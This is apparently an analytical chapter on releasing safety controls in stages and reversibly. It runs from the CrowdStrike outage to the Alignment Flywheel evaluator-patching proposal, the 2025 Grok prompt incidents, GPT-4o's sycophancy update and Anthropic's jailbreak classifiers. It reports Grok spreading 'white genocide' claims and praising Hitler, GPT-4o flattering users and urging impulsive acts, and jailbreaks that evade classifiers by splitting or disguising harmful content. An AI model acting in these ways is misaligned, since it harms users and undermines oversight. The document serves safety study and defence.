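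Any of the first five remedies would probably have prevented this crash. CrowdStrike added the bounds check on 25 July and planned to send it to existing sensors by 9 August. The check protects against any mistake that leads the sensor to look for a value that is not there, but not against a well-formed rule that blocks legitimate programs.

Staged rollout would have reduced the damage, though it would not have prevented the crash, and it also works against faults that nobody has thought of. If the first group had contained 1% of the affected machines, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Under the new procedure, CrowdStrike installs content on its own computers first, so perhaps no customer would have been affected. The July fault was easy to catch this way because its effects were immediately visible, whereas a rule that fails to detect an attack, with no visible error,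 could pass through every stage. The Alignment Flywheel, a release procedure for AI safety checks described below, also relies on staging.

None of these ideas was new in 2024. Swalwell reminded the hearing that in 2007 another security company, Symantec, had released an update that crashed customers' computers. Symantec then introduced automatic rollback and gradual releases, and moved code out of the kernel. CrowdStrike already released its sensor code in stages, but not its content, because it classed the content as data.

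### Data that can do as much damage as code

CrowdStrike's root cause analysis describes the content as "configuration data; it is not code or a kernel driver". This is accurate, since the file contained no instructions for the processor to run. But the file determined which value the kernel code would try to read, which was enough to crash the machine. Meyers told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the company now treats content updates as code, which he did not think was standard in the industry.

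How much testing an update gets should therefore depend on what the update can cause the system to do, regardless of its file type. The same applies to the text a guard model reads, which is not code either.

A tighten-only rule would not have stopped the July update, because the update permitted nothing that the slow tier forbade. CrowdStrike meant it to gather information about possible new attack techniques. The formula S ∩ F limits which actions a fast update can permit, but only while the enforcing software keeps running. The slow tier must therefore also tolerate bad input from the fast one. It can do this by checking each new file before using it, keeping the last working version, and reverting to that version automatically after repeated crashes. An AI guardrail without these protections could fail in a similar way. If it refuses every action when it is down, as Oswal and Cadeddu's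 engine does, one malformed rule file could stop all of an organisation's agents at once.

Microsoft, which also makes security software, recommends a further separation, in which a small component in the kernel would collect data and block attacks while an ordinary program outside it would manage updates and read their content. A bad file would then crash only that program, which Windows can restart. Microsoft has similarly moved its own code for reading font files out of the kernel. The drawback for security companies is that kernel drivers can monitor more of what happens on a computer, can load earlier and are harder for an attacker to disable.

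### The case for speed

CrowdStrike argues that it needs fast updates because attackers change their methods quickly. When the company learns of a new technique from an attack on one customer, it can protect the others only once they receive the new rules. Customers can now delay or refuse these updates, but Meyers warned that those who wait will not have the latest information about threats. He also said that CrowdStrike could not override their choice, even if the danger was serious. A hospital that delays updates to avoid another crash may therefore lack protection while an attack is spreading.

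This is a good reason to have a fast tier, but a weak defence of how CrowdStrike released this file. The update was meant to collect information on techniques that attackers might use, so delaying it a few hours to test it on the company's own computers would probably have done customers little harm. An update against an attack already in progress would justify a shorter trial.

The slow tier can also be made more robust with little loss of speed. A bounds check or an automatic recovery mode needs to be built only once and hardly delays later updates. Such protections make quick releases safer by limiting the damage from a faulty update. Staging delays each update but need not reduce the number of updates. IT Brew's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress for July outage* (2024) reported that, after tightening its reviews, the company was still releasing 10 to 12 content updates a day.

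### Changes since the outage

CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) reports that the company's Windows and macOS sensors can now detect repeated crashes and switch to a safe mode without human help. An automated system releases content to one group of machines after another. Customers can set different schedules for test machines, workstations and critical systems, or lock a system to a specific content version. These changes address the simultaneous release and manual repairs that made the outage so damaging. The evidence for them is the company's own description, which gives no failure rates, although CrowdStrike says that outside experts regularly review its code and procedures.

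Control over timing helps only customers who use it. A year after the outage, an expert quoted by Euronews (2025) expected that many companies had updated their plans for such incidents but many others had done little or nothing.

The companies have not settled how much security software belongs in the kernel. OODA Loop's *Ongoing Lessons from the 2024 CrowdStrike Outage* reports that Microsoft previewed a system in 2025 that lets security products run outside the kernel, so that a product that fails does less damage to the rest of the computer. CrowdStrike says kernel access is still critical because attackers operate there too, but it has started a project to explore alternatives and says it will adopt Microsoft's if they protect customers equally well.

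## Safety patches that are signed, staged and reversible: the Alignment Flywheel

CrowdStrike sent its faulty rules to every customer at once, and many of the crashed computers could not receive the correction. *The Alignment Flywheel* (Malomgré and Simoens, Ghent University, 2026) proposes a release procedure for AI safety checks that addresses both problems. The paper puts the safety judgement in a component separate from the model that acts, and operators can correct, test and release that component in small steps.

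### A safety evaluator outside the model

The design has four parts. A proposer, which can be any AI system, drafts an action or plan. A safety evaluator scores the draft. An enforcement layer applies explicit risk rules to the score to decide whether to allow the draft, block it, ask for a revision or pass it to a person. Meanwhile, a governance process, run by people, AI agents or both, looks for the evaluator's mistakes and repairs them. The paper calls the evaluator the "Safety Oracle", but it is unrelated to the detector of that name in the Cournot experiment.

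Malomgré and Simoens's central principle, which they call patch locality, is that operators can fix many new failures by changing the evaluator and its audit records, without retraining the proposer. If a hospital's assistant starts advising patients to stop taking a blood thinner, retraining the model is slow and expensive, and may alter its behaviour on unrelated questions. A patch to the evaluator can block this kind of reply without changing the model.

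How local a patch can be depends on how the evaluator works. *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026), which introduced the Flywheel, describes a trade-off. An evaluator that compares each case with stored examples is easy to correct, because each example affects only similar cases, but it often performs poorly on complex data. A deep neural network handles complex data better, but editing its weights can destroy other things it has learned.

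### The evaluator's uncertainty and the auditors' coverage

With each safety score, the evaluator returns its prediction uncertainty, u, which expresses how unsure it is of the score. The governance process adds a second number, the audit-coverage uncertainty uₐ, which is high if it has checked few cases of that kind. The paper's basic policy is:

- if u or uₐ reaches its limit, hold the draft and send it for review;
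- if both are below their limits and the score is unsafe, block the draft;
- if both are below their limits and the score is safe, allow it.

In the paper's main example, a patient reports a possible side effect and asks whether to keep taking a newly prescribed drug. A clinician has the hospital's assistant draft the reply. The evaluator may rate the draft as safe with high confidence, but the hospital has audited little advice of this kind, so uₐ is over its limit. The enforcement layer holds the draft for clinical review and adds the case to the audit queue.

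The second number, uₐ, is useful because u comes from the evaluator, which can be confidently wrong. But uₐ depends on how the auditors sort cases into kinds. In one of the paper's demonstrations, each kind is a combination of request type, evidence quality and urgency. A question about a rare drug interaction could therefore count as audited even if the auditors had checked only simpler medication questions.

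The medical demonstrations also relax the policy, so that a high uₐ holds a draft only if the evidence is weak and the safety score is below 0.85. This prevents routine, well-supported messages from going to a person just because nobody has audited their kind yet. But if the evaluator wrongly gives an unaudited kind of advice a score of 0.9, the audit check doesn't apply, even though it is most needed for such confident mistakes.

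### From a failure to a released patch

One of the demonstrations simulates a website where patients message their care team. The steps below follow one failure from it, with the release steps taken from the paper's general procedure:

1. **Discovery.** A "Red Team" of test programs invents a patient who asks about stopping warfarin, a blood thinner. The drafted reply says that the patient could stop taking it and switch to another drug. The evidence is conflicting, and the draft would go only to a nurse for review.
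2. **Verification.** A checker compares the draft with the hospital's written norms. One norm forbids phrases such as "stop taking" unless the evidence supports the advice, so the checker records a confirmed breach. Norms that require judgement go to a human reviewer or a language model.
3. **Triage.** Software groups similar breaches and ranks the groups by risk.
4. **Repair.** An AI assistant drafts a patch and a human supervisor approves, changes or rejects it. Here the patch blocks the phrase "stop taking", requires a clinician's review for medication advice without good evidence, and marks this kind of case as audited.
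5. **Regression test.** The patched evaluator must still handle a stored set of cases correctly. The earlier paper adds a second test, in which the Red Team attacks the patch itself.
6. **Signing.** The supervisor signs a batch containing the corrections, the test results, and the evaluator's old and new version numbers.
7. **Staged rollout.** The release manager, a person or a program, releases the batch in stages. If a regression appears, the manager records a rollback and instructs the systems to carry it out.

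Triage ranks each group with a formula:

priority = sum over the group's failures of severity × max(0, limit on u − u) × novelty.

Suppose a breach has severity 5 and novelty 1, and the evaluator's uncertainty u was 0.1, below the limit of 0.5. The breach adds 5 × (0.5 − 0.1) × 1 = 2 to the priority of its group. With an uncertainty of 0.6, the same breach would add nothing, because the enforcement layer would have held the draft. Reviewers therefore first see the mistakes the evaluator made with low uncertainty.

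Some failures cannot wait for all seven steps. The monitoring team can put a temporary block directly into the enforcement layer and log it for a person to deal with later. Such a block is a tighten-only rule, so it can safely skip the full procedure as long as a wrongful refusal does little harm.

### What the signature and version checks prevent

The signature prevents anyone without the signing key from issuing a batch or altering an approved one on its way to the hospital's systems, but it doesn't show that the patch is good. The version number identifies the evaluator version a batch was built on, so a system that missed one update cannot install the next on the wrong version. Every logged decision also includes the version in force, so an auditor can trace a wrongful refusal to a particular patch.

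An attacker could still try to reinstall an old version of the evaluator, whose weaknesses may be well known by now. The design therefore includes an anti-rollback check, which rejects outdated versions even if their signatures are valid. This check could also block a legitimate rollback, so the release manager has to authorise the older version explicitly. Reissuing the old contents under a new version number would also work.

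Malomgré and Simoens also want a limit on how long a rollback takes to reach every system. In the meantime, if the evaluator does not respond quickly enough, the enforcement layer can block high-risk actions and pass them to a person, and it can let low-risk actions proceed and log them. This works only if the enforcement layer keeps running when the evaluator fails.

### Results of the two demonstrations

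The first demonstration repaired an evaluator that had learned from an expert's path through a cube divided into 8,000 cells. The evaluator should approve only cells near the path. Before the repair, it approved 783 of those, but also cells far from the path. Each patch lowered the scores around one wrongly approved point, and a planner shrank or rejected patches that would have lowered the scores of correctly approved cells too much. After 12 rounds of patches, no wrongly approved cells remained, and all 783 correctly approved cells were still approved.

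In a separate comparison, the planner finished after 16 rounds and 834 patches. A simpler method with fixed-size patches had not finished after more than 25 rounds and 1,500 patches, although it ran on slightly different data.

The result for the good cells is weaker than it looks. Each cell began with a score of at least 0.86 and counted as preserved if its score stayed above 0.005, so it could have lost nearly all of its score without counting as a regression. The planner allowed each good cell to lose at most 0.10 per round, but this limit reset every round, so small losses could accumulate, as in the drift described for VEPA. Malomgré and Simoens do not report how far the scores fell, and they note that checking a grid guarantees nothing about points between its cells.

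The planner also overestimated what its patches would achieve. In the second round, it predicted that 42 patches would remove all 993 flawed points found so far, but 357 flawed cells remained. In the paper's example batch, the regression evidence includes this kind of prediction. A supervisor should instead see the results of a new scan before signing.

The second demonstration consists of three simulated medical settings with invented cases. The table shows two of them, the patient website with 15 cases and a more complex setting with 18. The third gave the same counts as the website.

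| | Allowed | Blocked | Sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient website, before patches | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| After one batch | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| After two batches | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Complex setting, before patches | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| After one batch | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| After two batches | 9 | 9 | 0 |

In each setting, the evaluator ended up blocking all the unsafe drafts and allowing the rest. The three drafts that moved from "sent to a person" to "allowed" already proposed a clinician's review, so allowing them did not send unreviewed advice to patients. The proposer never changed, which fits patch locality, but it only passed on prewritten drafts, whereas a real model could have rephrased the blocked advice.

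The warfarin patch has two faults that these cases could not reveal. The norm forbids "stop taking" only when the evidence is weak, but the patch blocks the phrase in every reply, even in sensible advice such as "Do not stop taking warfarin before you have spoken to us". The patch also marks a whole kind of case as audited based on only one confirmed breach. A hospital should first require many checked cases, including some with acceptable replies.

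Malomgré and Simoens say the medical demonstrations do not validate clinical adequacy. They acknowledge that they have not measured delay, operating cost or long-term improvement in a real deployment, and they assume a usable evaluator exists but do not show how to build one. The demonstrations apparently did not test the release safeguards. The example batch has the words "regression-verified" in place of a cryptographic signature, and its field for rollout information is empty.

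### When the model changes and the evaluator does not

Because the evaluator and the proposer are separate, operators can update them at different times, which can leave them mismatched. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) examines safety classifiers that read a model's embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent text internally. These classifiers can fail abruptly when a model update shifts the embeddings by only 1–2%, and their confidence no longer indicates whether they are right. The paper recommends retraining such a classifier at every model update. An evaluator that reads only the finished draft avoids this problem, but a new model may still write drafts unlike those in the tests.

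An operator may not notice the failure for some time. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) points out that a classifier whose accuracy has dropped from 95% to 80% gives no error signal until someone supplies the correct answers. If it checked 1,000 drafts a day, its daily mistakes would rise from 50 to 200.

The Flywheel's monitors compare the pattern of decisions between proposer versions, so they could detect a sudden rise in refusals but might miss new errors that leave the share of refusals unchanged. The audit-coverage number may not help, because the demonstrations record coverage by kind of case, not by model version. After a model update, an operator should therefore rerun the regression tests and treat earlier audits as out of date until the new pairing has passed.

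### Too few reviewers

In the medical demonstrations, 60–67% of cases went to a person before any patches. The share in a real hospital would probably be lower, since the demonstrations include many deliberately difficult cases. But even if only 10% of 1,000 daily messages needed review, at five minutes each, clinicians would spend more than eight hours a day on them.

Malomgré and Simoens treat expert attention as scarce, so their software groups similar failures and applies an expert's verdict on one case to the rest of the group. This saves time, but if two grouped cases differ in a medically important way, the software applies the wrong verdict to one of them. An overworked hospital could instead empty the queue by raising the limit on uₐ, which would let more unaudited advice through.

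### Failures beyond a patch and changes to the norms

Patching the evaluator cannot fix every failure. If its input omits a patient's kidney disease, no patch can make it account for the disease. Blocking bad answers also does not teach the assistant to give better ones. If half of the assistant's medication advice is wrong, even a perfect evaluator leaves clinicians to write the blocked replies themselves, so retraining the assistant is the better remedy.

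A missing norm is harder to notice. The checker looks for breaches of the written norms, so it will not flag a harmful reply that no norm covers. It then logs the case as successfully defended, to discourage the Red Team from trying it again. People can add norms and submit their own cases, but they first have to recognise the harm.

The norms would form the slow tier in a two-tier system. Malomgré and Simoens assign them to a "governance authority" but don't specify who that is or how it should approve a change. Their software also allows an ordinary batch to include a norm update, although none of the demonstrations included one. A supervisor who can sign both kinds of change can weaken the standard the checker uses to find failures. An automatic conflict check like VEPA's would not prevent this.

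The hospital could require different signatures depending on what a batch changes. A supervisor on duty could sign a new block alone, because it only restricts the assistant. Changing a norm, raising an uncertainty limit or marking a kind of advice as audited can let more drafts through, so these changes would also need the signature of the committee that owns the norms.

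## Changes to live chatbots that review missed: Grok and GPT-4o in 2025

The Flywheel's release procedure is still a proposal, but companies already change public chatbots while people are using them. They can train and release a new version of the model or edit the system prompt. A prompt edit needs no training and applies to every conversation that starts after the servers load it. The system prompt therefore works as a fast tier, and an operator can use it to loosen a chatbot's behaviour as easily as to restrict it. As with guard models that read prose, no program can prove that an edit only tightens the rules.

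### An unreviewed prompt edit in May 2025

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs a chatbot called Grok. Users of the social network X can tag it in a post and get a public reply. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the prompt behind these replies, and Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported. DeepLearning.AI's *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations* quotes an instruction that applied "even if the query is unrelated", which would explain why the subject appeared in conversations about other things.

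xAI's statement, quoted by IT-Online, said that the change directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic" and violated the company's internal policies. xAI had a code review process for prompt changes, but whoever made this one circumvented it. The company did not name the person, as Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* pointed out. It gave the time of the change but not of its reversal, so its statement doesn't establish how long the change was live.

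xAI had already blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources. The independent AI researcher Simon Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, reproduces a since-deleted post by Igor Babuschkin of xAI, apparently about that case. Babuschkin wrote that an employee had changed the prompt "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", thinking it would help. If so, one well-meaning person could alter Grok's replies to everybody.

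After the May incident, xAI made three promises:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could review every change.
- It would add checks to ensure that employees could not modify the prompt without review.
- It would set up a team to respond around the clock to bad answers that its automated systems missed.

### Old instructions in new code, July 2025

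Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated code "upstream" of the X bot. The update added outdated instructions to those Grok received and was live for 16 hours. xAI had not changed the underlying language model.

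xAI experimented with the added instructions and identified three lines as responsible. The first described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second was to reflect the tone and context of a post, and the third was to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. Matching the tone of a gardening thread would do little harm, but in a thread full of hate speech, the instructions led Grok to continue in the same vein when it should have refused.

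The full statement, reposted on a website called *Groks instructies*, also describes xAI's normal tests. The company first tests the language model alone, then connects it to the X bot and tests the combination, including the bot's prompt, against a range of user personas. xAI did not say whether the upstream update went through these tests. Either the tests missed a serious fault, or a code change could alter the prompt without the checks that xAI applies to the bot. The second possibility would resemble CrowdStrike's practice of sending out content updates without the staged release it used for its sensor code.

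xAI's staff noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July and switched the bot off at about 3:13 p.m., so at least three hours passed in between. xAI gave no reason for the delay. A kill switch like this needs no diagnosis, so an operator can reasonably let one person on duty use it at once.

Observers at first blamed a different instruction. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) pointed to a line that xAI had added over the weekend and removed on 8 July. The line told Grok not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. The timing fits xAI's account somewhat better, because the weekend line had been in place for longer when the replies attracted wide attention on 8 July. But xAI published no results from its experiments, and the two sets of instructions may have reinforced each other.

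### A full review that missed flattery

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made the model itself too eager to please. It flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, a score that the model is trained to increase. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one, so training on their ratings can make a model more agreeable. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

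OpenAI reviewed the combined model in four ways:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Mathematics, coding, chat and personality, using stored examples | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly direct harm by malicious users, plus sensitive topics such as suicide | No report of a failure; none of the release tests tracked flattery |
| Expert testing | Specialists' impressions from long conversations | Some found that the behaviour "felt" slightly off |
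| Trial with a small share of users | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users seemed to like the model |

The trial could not correct the training error because OpenAI relied partly on users' ratings both to train the model and to judge it. A model that has learned to win approval through flattery will do well on such a test, just as a firm in the Cournot experiment could improve its grade without lowering its prices. A larger trial would have measured users' approval more precisely and supported the same wrong decision. Staging a release helps only if the measure used to decide whether to continue gets worse when the product does.

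The expert testers came closest to finding the fault. Their concerns were about tone and style, and none explicitly flagged flattery, although OpenAI's written principles for model behaviour discourage it and its staff had discussed the risk. These impressions were OpenAI's only grounds for holding back the update. It launched the update and later described this as "the wrong call". Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was giving the results of automated tests and user trials more weight than the testers' concerns.

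That criticism benefits from hindsight. Experienced testers may often feel that a new version is slightly off, even when it turns out well. OpenAI did not report how often this happens, so outsiders cannot estimate how many good updates a tester's veto would delay. A more modest rule would require the team to investigate such an impression before launch. In this case, a tester could have given the old and new models the same bad idea, such as quitting a job in anger, and compared how readily each approved of it.

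### The prompt edit before the rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, 24 April, and finished on Friday. It monitored early use over the next two days and by Sunday had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night, it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday, it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults.

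The edit therefore gave users some protection a day or more before the rollback was complete. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, so even a partial improvement over one day could affect many conversations. OpenAI says the edit was meant to mitigate "much of the negative impact", but gives no measurements.

A prompt edit like this can only be a stopgap, because it adds an instruction against flattery but leaves the weights that training had shaped to flatter. Stated rules also proved unreliable in the Cournot experiment. Restoring the old model removed the cause. OpenAI's servers could still load the earlier version, unlike the computers that CrowdStrike's update had crashed.

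### What OpenAI changed in its release criteria

OpenAI's safety tests could already block a launch, but it had used its measurements of problems such as hallucination and deception mostly to follow progress. Under the new criteria, hallucination, deception, unreliability and a bad personality can each block a launch. OpenAI committed to acting on indirect measurements or testers' judgements even when a user trial looks good. It also said that it would:

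- add tests for flattery to the release process;
- give more weight to hands-on testing;
- in some cases, let volunteers try a model before launch and comment on it;
- announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations.

These changes address the right fault, but the statement sets no threshold for blocking a launch and does not name who decides. If the people responsible for the launch date also judge whether a tester's doubts are serious, they could make the same decision again under the new criteria. Volunteers may help less than expected, since they could enjoy the flattery, as the trial users apparently did. To catch it, they would have to answer questions about specific behaviour, such as whether the model had challenged a mistaken belief.

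### Who may change a live prompt

Grok and GPT-4o needed different fixes. In May, a single employee could bypass xAI's review of changes to a powerful control over Grok. OpenAI carried out its review of GPT-4o, but measured the wrong things. It then used the same kind of control to help limit the damage.

| | Grok, May | Grok, July | GPT-4o, April |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | The system prompt | Code that added old instructions to the prompt | The model's training |
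| Review | Circumvented | Unclear whether the usual tests covered this change | Completed, with mostly good results |
| Time live | From 14 May; end not stated | About 16 hours | About three days until the prompt edit and five until the end of the rollback |
| First response | Reversal of the edit | Switching off the bot | A prompt edit |

Separation of duties means that the person who writes a change cannot also approve and release it. To enforce this, the release software must block any prompt that a second person has not approved, for instance by requiring signatures like those in the Flywheel. This would have stopped the May edit unless the employee could also sign for the reviewer or turn off the check.

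A second engineer's approval might not have stopped the July change. xAI never called that change unauthorised, and the second engineer could have approved the code without realising that it would revive old instructions. The approval therefore has to cover the complete text that reaches the model, including anything other software adds. Tests of that text should include hostile threads. After the incident, xAI simulated the posts and threads that had triggered Grok's behaviour, and it could keep those cases as a regression test for later changes.

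If every edit had required the full procedure, ChatGPT's users would have had the flattering model for longer. An operator could instead keep two trained people on call, one to write an emergency edit and the other to approve it after a short test. The edit would expire unless the regular reviewers adopted it, and by then a rollback may have made it unnecessary. OpenAI doesn't say who approved its Sunday-night edit or what tests it passed, so the edit's success is weak evidence that emergency edits are safe without a check.

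Researchers disagree about how much to blame the prompt. Alex Mahadevan, an AI expert at the Poynter Institute, told PolitiFact that a single sentence can fundamentally change how these systems respond. In Willison's *14 posts tagged "grok"*, the programmer Ian Bicking argues that a small prompt change could not push other companies' models into racism and Nazism. Both may be right, since a model's training can serve as a slow tier that limits what a prompt can make it do. According to xAI, the July instructions led Grok to ignore its "core values", so the company had reason to strengthen the model as well as its control over the prompt.

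A separate guardrail that checked each reply before publication would have given more protection, because editing the prompt would not change the guardrail. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) describes input and output filters, but only for weapons of mass destruction and cyberterrorism. It also lists system prompts among xAI's safeguards, which makes it more important to control who can edit them.

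### How far xAI kept its promises

xAI did publish prompts, and for a time it published changes too. On 15 July 2025, it reported that Grok 4, its new model, was searching the web when users asked for its surname and finding the "MechaHitler" meme. Withdrawing the July instructions had stopped the original replies, but the public reaction to them was now part of what Grok read. Grok 4 was also searching for Musk's opinions when users asked what it thought. Willison (2025) found the corresponding edits in the public repository, including a new line telling Grok to base its responses on independent analysis. Anyone could compare the old and new wording.

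The record was incomplete, however. The published history did not include the line about offending people, which xAI blamed for the July replies. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that instructions against misuse, apparently added in late August, appeared in the repository only later. OECD's *Leaked Grok AI Prompts Reveal Risky and Harmful Personas* (2025) records that prompts for several Grok personas also leaked that month. xAI had not yet released some of these personas, so its promise may not have covered them.

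In November, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) still credited xAI with publishing its prompts regularly. The repository included prompts for Grok 3, Grok 4 and the X bot at the time. Updates may have stopped soon afterwards. A 31 May 2026 copy of *grok-prompts*, a third-party tracking page by SourcePulse, dated the last change to six months earlier. This is weak evidence, because the same page describes the repository as actively updated, and the live prompts may not have changed during those months. But in April 2026 Willison called Anthropic the only major AI laboratory to publish its chat systems' prompts, which suggests he no longer counted xAI.

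The other two promises are harder to check. In May, xAI did not say what its additional checks were, and after the July incident it announced more "pre-release processes" without describing them. It said in July that technical staff monitored the bot and that users' feedback helped them. Its December 2025 framework also mentions monitoring public comments on X. These statements don't show whether a team works around the clock or how quickly it responds.

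### What outsiders can verify from published prompts

A published prompt lets outsiders read the stated rules and object to them. After the July fix, for example, The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* reported that the new prompt told Grok to assume bias in the media and on X. Readers could judge that instruction regardless of what xAI said about the bot's neutrality. A dated history of the prompt also makes it harder for a company to weaken a rule quietly.

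Outsiders cannot tell from the repository whether the published text is the one in use. Willison said xAI copied its prompts there by hand, and he recommended updating the repository automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. This would prevent delays and forgotten updates, but it would still have missed the July instructions if the software had copied only the main prompt file, because other code added them later.

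Some of the files are templates that software partly fills in during operation, and a reader cannot see everything it inserts. Anthropic's published prompts also leave out some text, namely the descriptions of the tools that the model can use. A company could publish the assembled text with users' personal details removed, along with a digest of each version. An outsider would still need the company, or an auditor with access to its servers, to confirm that the digest matched what the model received.

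Asking the chatbot for its prompt is a poor substitute. One user reported that Grok 4 Heavy, an expensive version of the model, refused to display it. Willison later added that the cause might be a display fault, and that text other users obtained might have come from a web search for the ordinary Grok 4 prompt. He could not tell which explanation was right.

Even reading a complete prompt does not show how it will affect a chatbot's behaviour. Willison read the published instructions on 10 July and suspected the line about politically incorrect claims. This was a reasonable guess, but xAI contradicted it in a statement two days later. Publishing the prompt would have helped even less in diagnosing GPT-4o, because the fault came from training. Readers could have seen the instruction against flattery that OpenAI added on Sunday night, but the fault could have appeared without any change to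 the earlier prompt.

Publication also does not prevent a bad edit if the text appears only when the edit takes effect. The May edit went live in the middle of the night in California, and public review could at best have helped people find it afterwards. A company could publish ordinary changes a few days in advance and wait for comments. Urgent edits cannot wait, so they depend on the second person's approval and a later audit that compares the approved text with the server logs.

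## Frontier developers: published safety frameworks and quickly changed safeguards

An AI company can change other controls besides the system prompt while people are using its models. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, also filter requests and replies for dangerous content, and retrain the filters when somebody gets past them. Above these safeguards are their published policies on catastrophic risk, which company leaders review before each policy change. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described both tiers in some detail. Its filters have improved considerably by its own measurements, but its policy has changed more often than one would expect of a tier meant to change slowly.

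### Anthropic's policy and the safeguards under it

Anthropic's slow tier is its Responsible Scaling Policy, which first took effect in September 2023. Before 2026, the policy tied dangerous capabilities to required protections called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) covers models that might significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For these models, the policy required safeguards that withstand persistent attempts at misuse. Anthropic also had to find and repair breaches before they could meaningfully increase anyone's ability to cause a catastrophe. The company could choose how to meet these requirements.

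These measures form the fast tier. They are meant mainly to stop jailbreaks (techniques for getting a model past its safeguards), especially universal ones, which work for most questions in a field.

- Real-time classifiers check requests and replies and block dangerous ones.
- Slower, more powerful classifiers search past conversations for jailbreaks that worked.
- Customers with a legitimate need can apply for an exemption from the blocking, and staff vet them by hand.
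- Anthropic pays $1,500 to $26,000 for a report of a universal jailbreak, and hires firms to watch public forums and black markets for others.
- Under "rapid response", engineers adjust the classifiers, often within one to ten days. A more fundamental repair may take weeks or months.

### From a written rule to a retrained classifier

Anthropic builds its real-time classifiers from a written list of rules, which it calls a constitution. (This is unrelated to the prompt text of that name in the Cournot experiment.) In an example from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons agents. Language models generate example conversations from the rules, some permitted and some forbidden, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them. The permitted examples matter as much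 as the forbidden ones, because a classifier trained only on dangerous chemistry might block all chemistry.

If Anthropic moves a topic from permitted to forbidden, the change reaches users only after the company generates new examples, trains a new classifier on them and releases it. The guard models described earlier would apply the change at once because they read the current rules at each request. Anthropic's process is slower, but it lets the company test the finished classifier, which then stays the same until the next release. An auditor who approved only the constitution would still not know how the classifier behaves, because that also depends on the generated examples and the training.

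### How Anthropic tested rapid response

A new jailbreak can also call for retraining even when the rules have not changed. To retrain, Anthropic has language models write many variations on the reported attack and adds them to the training data.

To measure how well this works, Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts from past red-teaming, in which people had attacked a system to find its weaknesses, and split them by time stamp into an earlier and a later half. It trained a classifier on variations of the attacks in the earlier half and tested it on the later half. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%, or from roughly 880 prompts to 42. Creating the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another one to two hours, though getting it into production could add days.

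Splitting the data by time was sensible, because a random split would have put near-copies of the same attack in both halves. But the people who wrote the later prompts were still attacking the old system. If they had faced the new classifier, they would have seen which attempts failed and tried something else. They may also have been refining their own earlier attacks, which would make the later prompts easier to predict than a stranger's. The twentyfold reduction therefore shows that Anthropic can quickly stop variations on a known attack, but not how long the repair would last. Anthropic expects some attacks to get round these measures entirely and to require a different kind of defence.

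The retraining also increased the share of questions that the classifier wrongly blocked in a set of graduate-level biology questions, from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic believes that training on more examples of harmless advanced biology would probably reduce this. A company could easily miss such a regression during a staged rollout if it watched only the average refusal rate, because few users ask about advanced biology.

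### How long a jailbreak stays usable

If jailbreaks appear one at a time, the share of days on which one works is roughly

days needed to find and repair it ÷ days between new jailbreaks.

Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in five to ten, or about 36 to 73 days a year. If each took ten days to fix, Anthropic would meet that expectation only if they appeared no more than once every 50 to 100 days, compared with once every five to ten days if fixes took one day. Retraining and evaluating the classifier takes under three hours, so Anthropic would gain most by noticing attacks sooner and releasing the repaired classifier faster.

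The company accepts this much exposure because it believes that a would-be weapon maker without expert knowledge would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that works for three days would be of limited use. It acknowledges that someone might instead get a useful plan in one short session and carry it out without further help. If so, quick repairs would protect much less, and more would depend on how hard the classifiers are to break. Repairs also can't begin while an attacker keeps a jailbreak secret and the monitoring misses it.

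### The two-stage system of January 2026

The first Constitutional Classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic. They also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points and increased computation by 23.7%. Further testing showed that attackers could get around the classifiers by splitting harmful material into harmless-looking pieces, or by having the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless on its own.

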